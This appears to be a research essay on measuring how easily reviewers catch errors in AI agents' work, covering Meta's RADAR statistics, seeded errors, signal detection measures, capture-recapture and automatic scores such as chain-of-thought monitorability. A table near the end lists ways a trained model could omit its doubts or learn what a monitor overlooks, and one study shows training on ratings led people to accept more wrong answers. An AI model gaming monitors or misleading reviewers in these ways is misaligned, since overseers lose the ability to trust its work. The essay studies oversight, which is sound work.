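These ratios are weak evidence of how well RADAR reviews code, because it handles only diffs that Meta expects to be safe. A company might have 100,000 routine diffs, 2 of which cause incidents, and 100,000 harder diffs, 100 of which do. A system that approved every routine diff without reading it would then have one fiftieth the incident rate of the harder diffs, the same ratio as RADAR's.

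The risk score alone could account for much of the gap. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging the riskiest 10% of diffs and catching 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged diffs would then cause incidents 13.5 times as often as the rest, before any review. Selecting diffs by this score might also explain why RADAR's advantage is so much larger for incidents than for reverts, since the model was trained mainly to predict incidents. The rule that removes runbooks after an incident widens the gap further.

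The published rates may also be too low as a measure of landed diffs, because they are shares of all the diffs RADAR reviewed, including the 38% it didn't land. If every revert and incident came from a diff it did land, the rates per landed diff would be 1.6 times as high. RADAR's diffs would then have about half the revert rate and about 1/31 of the incident rate of other landed diffs. Those differences would still be large, and statistical tests make chance a very unlikely explanation, but the tests can't correct for the selection of easy diffs.

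A footnote in the paper contains more relevant evidence, because it addresses what human review would have added. Experts at Meta examined every incident involving a RADAR diff and apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. However, the paper doesn't give the number of incidents, and it is hard to judge afterwards what a reviewer would have noticed beforehand. The experts also worked for the company that built the system. Anthropic has a more direct commercial interest in its comparison of auto mode with human testers, because it sells the product.

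Meta could settle the matter by randomly assigning eligible diffs to human reviewers or RADAR, so that both groups would be equally easy. The experiment would have to be very large because incidents are so rare among these diffs, but few companies are in a better position to run one.

### How much time RADAR saved

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time from publishing a diff to closing it by "over 330%". A time can't fall by more than 100%, so they probably mean that diffs reviewed by people took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction 77%. If they mean 3.3 times as long, the reduction is 70%.

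The time that diffs spent waiting for review and under review fell by only 35%. If the total fell by 77%, faster review can't have been the main source of the saving. Suppose a typical diff took 100 hours with human review and takes 23 with RADAR. Even if review takes up all 23 hours, it took at most 36 before the 35% cut, so faster review saved no more than 13 of the 77 hours. This calculation is rough, because medians don't add up the way the hours of a single diff do. But it suggests that RADAR's diffs closed sooner largely for other reasons, for example because they were simple and their authors had little to revise.

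The researchers say they compared changes over time as RADAR expanded, but they don't publish the full statistical model. The time savings also cover only RADAR's own diffs, not any effect on the rest. Removing 331,720 diffs from the queue should leave reviewers more time for the difficult ones, which was the purpose of the system. To show that this happened, Meta would have to report whether people now review the remaining diffs sooner or find more errors in them.

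Skipping review also means that reviewers no longer learn about those parts of the code. Adams and colleagues think the trade-off is worthwhile for now, because the diffs RADAR handles differ from the ones people typically review, but they warn that this could change as RADAR takes on more. A developer who has seen only a tenth of a program's changes may be worse at reviewing the next difficult one.

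Outside software, the nearest equivalent to RADAR may be an accounts department that pays routine invoices automatically. An invoice from a known supplier for the usual amount could be paid without review, but a person would always have to check a new bank account number. The department could also count overpayments, much as Meta counts incidents. A legal or research team would find it harder to copy the system, because it has fewer near-identical tasks and may not learn of a mistake for years.

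## How to put a number on reviewability

To measure a detection rate, a team has to know how many errors the work contained, which everyday review doesn't reveal. The team can insert a known number of errors before the review, or have several people review the same work separately and estimate the total from how much their findings overlap. Automatic scores are cheaper because they need no reviewers, but a team first has to check that they predict whether people find errors.

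A team can use these methods to test granularity, batch size, legibility and ease of verification by changing one of these properties and seeing whether reviewers find more errors. Reversibility needs a different test, in which someone undoes the agent's action, records how long that takes and checks for anything left behind.

### Seeded errors

In 1972, Mills introduced the idea of seeding software with errors for testing, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). Suppose testers find 14 of 20 seeded errors, or 70%, and also 7 real ones. If they found 70% of the real errors too, there were about 10, and about 3 remain.

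This works only if seeded and real errors are equally hard to find. Briand and colleagues cite a 1984 argument that seeded errors are much easier to find. If the testers found only 35% of the real errors, there were 20 real errors in total, and 13 remain.

The simplest way to get realistic errors is to reuse real ones. Researchers produced the data that Briand and colleagues analysed by taking requirements documents, such as a 17-page description of a cash machine, and putting back the errors that people had made while developing them. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests AI reviewers on 95 real security flaws. The online shop could search its records for faults that it repaired after an agent's change, and reinsert them in similar code. The set should include omissions, which are common in agents' work, and errors that span several files. It should leave out errors that the shop's tests already catch,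 because reviewers would rarely see those.

Programmers use the same idea to judge tests. In mutation testing, a program makes many copies of the code, each with one small change, such as "more than" instead of "at least". *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) explains that tests "kill" a copy, or mutant, if they give a different output for it than for the original code. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. A mutant that dropped leading zeros would survive the shop's Chicago-only tests, so the shop would learn that its tests miss that error.

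Mutants are useful only if they resemble real faults or if tests that catch them also catch real faults. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) cites several studies of ordinary software that found a close link between mutants and real faults. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) cites evidence on both sides, including a study that concluded mutants may be a poor substitute for real faults when ranking tests. These studies cover tests, which run the code, while a reviewer mostly reads it. A mutant that few tests would catch might be obvious to a person, so a team should try its seeded errors on a few reviewers first.

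Language models can reduce the work of seeding faults. Meta has used them to turn a written concern into simulated faults, according to *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025). The shop could ask for faults that lose part of an address without causing a crash. But some generated changes are trivial or have no effect, and people have to sort through them. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) therefore argues for measuring the cost per useful, verified fault, and finds that a few well-chosen faults are more valuable than many poor ones.

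### What airports have learned from seeding

Airports seed errors every day by adding pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' bags and recording whether the security officer notices. Officers who miss too many have to retrain. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that officers at one European airport caught 88% of these fake threats.

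The researchers asked 51 officers to rate 600 of the images, and the officers found about a third unrealistic. Some objects seemed to float or pass through other items. Others were where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag.

Unrealistic threats are generally easier to spot, so the detection rate for real threats is probably below 88%. Comparisons between officers are more reliable, because those who do better on the false threats also do better in a separate certification test. Seeded errors in code are likewise likely to be better for comparing reviewers than for estimating how many real errors they catch. An error written in a different style from the surrounding code would stand out, and a reviewer could learn to look for the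 style instead of the error.

People also miss more threats when threats are rare, which is one reason airports add false ones. A test with 20 errors in 1,200 lines could therefore overstate how many errors reviewers catch in ordinary work. A team can reduce this problem by occasionally adding an error to real reviews, with the reviewers' agreement. The team then needs to automatically block the change from being merged until the error is gone.

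### Separating skill from a habit of rejecting

A reviewer can raise their detection rate just by rejecting more work. Signal detection theory separates this habit from the ability to tell good work from bad. It assumes that each item looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, that faulty items look more suspicious on average, and that the reviewer rejects anything above some threshold. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") gives the distance between the average faulty item and the average good one:

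d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the reviewer can't tell faulty work from good work.

Suppose Ana rejects 70% of faulty items and 10% of good ones. Her d′ is 0.52 − (−1.28), or 1.8. Ben rejects 90% of faulty items and 30% of good ones, so his d′ is 1.28 − (−0.52), also 1.8. They are equally good at telling faulty items from good ones, but Ben rejects on weaker evidence. If one item in ten is faulty, Ana judges 88% of items correctly and Ben only 72%. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of defective patches and 86% of acceptable ones, so its d′ was only 1.34 − 1.08, or about 0.3.

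A second measure, c, shows where the threshold is. It equals minus the average of the two z values, so it is +0.38 for Ana and −0.38 for Ben. A reviewer with a negative c tends to reject.

A loss of skill and a change in threshold need different remedies. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the example of factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This is usually because their threshold for calling an item faulty has moved, so remedies designed for a loss of skill would fail.

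In the experiment where students checked AI answers with and without highlights, the average rates imply that the highlights lowered d′ from 1.39 to 1.14 and raised c from 0.10 to 0.45. Students with highlights were therefore somewhat worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and more inclined to accept any answer.

A more detailed account of an agent's work can move the threshold the other way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had five AI models judge restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one. The models always saw a customer review that revealed the error. The study varied only the trace, a written account of how the recommending system had supposedly checked its answer.

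| Trace | Errors caught | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, claiming an extra check of one requirement | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

With the detailed traces, the models caught as many errors as before but rejected more good work, so accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that they had become worse at recognising errors. Without the restaurant names, the models couldn't tell which restaurant each customer review was about, and they cited this for about 60% of the false alarms. Adding the names cut false alarms a lot, although three of the five models still rejected more good work as the trace grew. The trace had little effect on the two Claude models.

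The result is weaker evidence that detailed traces don't reduce skill. The errors were so easy to find that even the models without a trace caught nearly all of them. When the detection rate is 100%, z is infinite, so researchers must adjust the counts slightly to calculate d′, and its exact value depends on the adjustment.

Chen and colleagues also compare the missed errors the detailed trace would avoid with the false alarms it would add. Among 1,000 items, half of them faulty, the trace would avoid 7 missed errors but add 105 false alarms, so it is worth using only if a missed error is more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one item in ten were faulty, it would avoid 1.4 missed errors and add 189 false alarms, and a missed error would have to be more than 135 times as bad.

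d′ is independent of the threshold only if suspicion follows a bell curve for both good and faulty items, with the same spread. A team can't check this from accept-or-reject decisions. It can if reviewers rate how sure they are, for example from 1 to 6, because each rating level acts as a separate threshold. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every level gives a "receiver operating characteristic" curve. The area under it is another measure of skill, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement.

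Code review also needs a definition of an item. A team could divide a change into blocks of about 20 lines and ask for a verdict on each. Someone then has to examine the objections to blocks without seeded errors, since some of them will identify real errors that nobody knew about.

### Estimating errors that nobody found

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, capture-recapture, can estimate the number of errors without seeding any.

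Suppose two people review the same change separately. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, so they probably found about half of all the errors. If 10 is half, the total is 20:

total ≈ 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain.

The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every error is equally easy to find. Both assumptions can fail:

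- **Some errors are harder.** Suppose a change has 30 errors, and each reviewer finds 12 of the 16 easy ones and none of the 14 hard ones. If 9 of their findings are the same, the estimate is 12 × 12 / 9 = 16. They have found 15 errors, so it seems that 1 remains when 15 do.
- **The reviewers talk.** They then find more of the same errors, which lowers the estimate.
- **The reviewers specialise.** If one looks at the database and the other at the web pages, they might have only 1 error in common. The estimate would then be 120.

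False alarms and duplicates also distort the result, so someone has to remove mistaken objections and match different descriptions of the same error before counting.

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on eight requirements documents with 15 to 29 known errors. Six to eight software professionals from a NASA centre had read each document separately, and the researchers calculated estimates for different combinations of readers. The estimates were usually too low. With two or three readers, no version was accurate enough to be useful. For four or more, the researchers recommend the "jackknife" estimator, which allows for some errors being harder to find than others.

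The simplest form of the jackknife estimates the total number of errors, including those that no reviewer found. With k reviewers, it adds (k − 1)/k times the number of errors that only one reviewer found to the number found overall. If four reviewers find 16 errors, and 6 of those were each found by only one reviewer, the estimate is 16 + 6 × ¾ = 20.5. Many errors found by only one reviewer suggest that all the reviewers missed some others.

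Few teams can assign four reviewers to every change, but they could do so for a sample. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most evaluations recommended the jackknife, but that experience of using the method in practice was lacking.

Using the same AI reviewer several times can save money, but the formula may then overstate the share of flaws found. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), models searched for security flaws twice. Depending on the model, the flaws found by both runs made up between 35% and 83% of those found by either. At 83%, if each run found the same number of flaws, the formula would imply that the two runs together had found 99% of all the flaws. It would give the same figure if the model had missed a whole type of flaw both times.

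*HoF-Bench* shows how large such a blind spot can be. Four passes by its best model found 65 of the 95 known flaws, while 40 passes by ten models found 84, so other models found at least 19 flaws that the best one missed. But one pass from each of the four leading models would find only about 68, so choosing different models doesn't make reviewers independent. A high capture-recapture estimate is a good reason to review again, but a low one is poor evidence that the work is clean.

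### Automatic scores

An automatic rater can score each piece of work within seconds. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have one AI model rate the reasoning another model writes before its answer. The rater gives two scores from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage measures whether it includes every step the person would need to reach the answer.

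The researchers first checked the rater on versions of one chemistry solution that they had made progressively less clear or less complete, and adjusted its instructions until its scores matched their own. They then automatically damaged solutions to hard problems, for example by putting them in code or removing paragraphs, and the scores fell as expected. This shows that the rater detects severe damage, but the researchers didn't test whether people find more errors in reasoning that scores higher.

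The scores also have limited use for ranking agents, because all five models tested averaged above 95% of the maximum on both measures. The rater scores only reasoning that led to a correct answer, and it ignores wrong turns by design. In one example from its instructions, the reasoning finds a triangle's long side with the Pythagorean theorem, then rejects the theorem in favour of an invented "Newton's law of triangles". It still gets full marks because the necessary steps are there and the final answer is right. This suits the scores' purpose, which is to detect when models stop reasoning in readable language. But an agent's clear and complete account of why it made postcodes numeric could also score well.

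OpenAI's measure of monitorability comes closer to measuring detection. As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, the measure multiplies the share of problem cases that a monitor flags by the share of other cases that it leaves alone. Ana and Ben would both score 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. Unlike d′, this product falls when the threshold is extreme. GPT-4.1's 91% and 14% give 0.13, less than the 0.25 for tossing a coin, even though GPT-4.1 told the cases apart slightly better than a coin would. The score also applies only to the monitor that produced it, so a high score with an AI monitor doesn't show that a person would do well.

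Other scores are meant to predict how much effort a review will take. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* uses only information available when someone opens a pull request, such as its text, its size and the project's history. This information explained only a modest part of the variation in the number of comments and the time to merge. Both measures are also poor proxies for reviewability, as the logs of everyday reviews showed.

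Readability formulas are an older, simpler measure. The Flesch–Kincaid formula converts the average length of sentences and words into a US school grade. Its designers fitted it to how well navy personnel understood training material. It can identify a report full of long sentences, but it doesn't detect mistakes in the work being described. For example, "The code turns each postcode into a number" is easy to read even though it describes a mistake.

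| Score | What developers checked it against | How training could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility and coverage | Deliberately damaged reasoning | The model writes a tidy account that omits its doubts |
| Monitorability | A particular monitor's correct and incorrect flags | The model learns what that monitor overlooks |
| Predicted review effort | Comments and time to merge | The agent changes descriptions or sizes without making errors easier to find |
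| Readability formula | People's understanding of short texts | The agent uses shorter words and leaves out details |

The last column lists possibilities, but Wen and colleagues found evidence of the danger. When they trained models on predicted human ratings, people accepted more wrong answers. Emmons and colleagues advise against training on their scores because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. A team that uses a score to choose between agents faces a milder form of the same problem. The team should keep some seeded errors out of training and check periodically that work with better scores still has a higher detection rate.

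Reviewers' star ratings record how easy a review felt, and Meta's risk score predicts incidents, so both need the same check.

### A protocol for comparing two formats

A team can combine these methods to test whether a change in format makes an agent's work easier to review. For example, it might compare one large pull request with six small ones.

1. Choose several pieces of finished work that have been in use long enough for most of their errors to have come to light.
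2. Insert about 20 errors in each, based on errors the agent has made before. Have a second person confirm that each one is an error and that the usual tests don't catch it.
3. Prepare each piece in both formats, with the same code, errors, tests and description.
4. Assign reviewers at random, so that each sees both formats but never the same piece twice. Vary which format comes first.
5. Let them work as they normally would, and record the time. Count an error as found only if the reviewer identifies what is wrong.
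6. Have someone who doesn't know which format a reviewer saw examine the remaining objections, and separate false alarms from real errors that nobody had seeded.
7. Report the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the time for each format, along with d′ and the range of results that chance could explain.

The fifth step keeps lucky rejections from counting as skill. Chen and colleagues made the same check and found that 98% of the models' correct rejections named the requirement the recommendation had broken.

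The last step matters because small tests can easily mislead. Suppose one reviewer finds 9 of 20 errors in the large change and another finds 14 of 20 in the small ones. The measured difference is 25 percentage points, but the true difference could be anywhere from about −5 to 55. With ten reviewers for each format and the same averages, the range would narrow to about 16 to 34 points. In practice the range would be wider, because reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

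### Choosing between detection and throughput

Suppose the shop runs the test on 1,200 lines with 20 seeded errors. (The numbers here are invented.) On average, reviewers of the large change find 9 errors in 90 minutes, and reviewers of the six small changes find 14 in 110 minutes. Review speed falls from 800 to 655 lines per hour, and missed errors fall from 11 to 6.

The shop should first check the false alarms. Suppose the change has 60 blocks of code, 40 of them without errors. If reviewers wrongly object to 4 of those 40 in both formats, d′ rises from 1.2 with large changes to 1.8 with small ones, so the small changes have made errors easier to recognise. But if false alarms rise from 2 with large changes to 6 with small ones, d′ stays at about 1.5, and the reviewers have mostly become stricter. The shop could perhaps get the same result by telling reviewers of large changes to object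 more often.

Splitting the change takes 20 more minutes and catches 5 more errors, or 4 minutes per extra error. Ordinary work has fewer errors than the test, so each extra error takes longer to catch. If 1,200 lines normally contain 2 errors, the same improvement catches only half an error more on average, which works out to 40 minutes per extra error. Splitting is then worthwhile only if a missed error would take up more than 40 minutes of someone's time.

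With more formats, the shop can draw a curve by plotting each format as a point, with reviewers' minutes on the horizontal axis and missed errors on the vertical axis. Points closer to the bottom left are better. The last three columns of the table add the reviewers' time to the cost of missed errors, assuming 2 errors per 1,200 lines.

| Format | Minutes | Lines per hour | Seeded errors missed | Total if a miss costs 1 hour | 2 hours | 10 hours |
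|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large change, skimmed | 40 | 1,800 | 16 | 136 min | 232 min | 1,000 min |
| Large change | 90 | 800 | 11 | 156 min | 222 min | 750 min |
| Large change, two reviewers | 180 | 400 | 8 | 228 min | 276 min | 660 min |
| Six small changes | 110 | 655 | 6 | 146 min | 182 min | 470 min |
| Six small changes, two reviewers | 220 | 327 | 3 | 238 min | 256 min | 400 min |

Skimming takes the least total time if a missed error causes less than about 70 minutes of later work. Between 70 minutes and about six hours, having one person review six small changes takes the least, and above six hours a second reviewer is worthwhile. Having two people review the large change is never sensible, because one person reviewing the small changes takes less time and misses fewer errors.

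Having one person carefully review the large change is never the cheapest option either. Its point on the graph lies above the straight line between skimming and six small changes, so the shop would do better to skim some changes and split others than to review them all whole. The curve therefore consists of two straight lines, one from skimming to six small changes and one from there to six small changes with two reviewers.

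The shop can use the same graph for different kinds of work. A mistake in the colour of a button might take ten minutes to fix, while one that corrupts addresses might take days. If false alarms differ between formats, the total should also include the time they waste. The calculation leaves out waiting. If reviewers are already near capacity, 20 more minutes per change could lengthen the queue far more than the table suggests.

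### Objections to the scores

Detection rates depend heavily on who is reviewing, as the experiments by Baum and colleagues showed. A company that reports a 70% detection rate for its agent's work has therefore told its customers very little unless their reviewers are similar to the ones it tested.

The usual reply is to have the same panel review the same work in two formats and compare the scores. A skilled reviewer raises both scores, so a difference between them is more likely to come from the format. For the same reason, fake threats can show which airport officer is better even though they probably overstate how many real threats officers catch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes between whether signs of a problem are accessible and whether the overseer can notice them. Using the same panel keeps the overseers' ability constant.

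But a panel's result may not apply to other reviewers. In tests by Chen and colleagues, detailed traces greatly increased false alarms in three models and hardly affected the other two. A panel made up only of Claude models would have missed the effect. The panel should therefore resemble the people or models that will do the reviewing. Each test also needs new errors, since reviewers remember old ones. New members should work alongside existing ones before anyone leaves or a developer withdraws a model.

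The choice of errors is a more serious problem because it can reverse a comparison. Suppose 15 of the shop's 20 seeded errors are each in one place and 5 span several parts of the change.

| Errors found | In one place (15) | Spanning several parts (5) | Total (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large change | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Six small changes | 13 | 1 | 14 |

Reviewers found 14 errors in the small changes and 9 in the large one. But if half of the agent's real errors span several parts, reviewers would find about 57% of errors in the large change and 53% in the small ones. The shop should therefore report each type of error separately and weight the results by how often its agent makes each type. The weights will be rough, because the shop knows only about errors that someone eventually found.

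A format that suits a database migration may not suit a new web page, so a score should state what kind of work it covers. The protocol transfers easily to tasks with clear right answers. An accounts department could change a digit in a supplier's bank account number, and a research team could alter a figure so that it no longer matches its source. Seeding a business strategy with bad judgement is much harder, because experts may disagree about which version is the mistake. For that kind of work, a team can measure how well reviewers check the facts behind a recommendation, but not how well they judge the recommendation itself.
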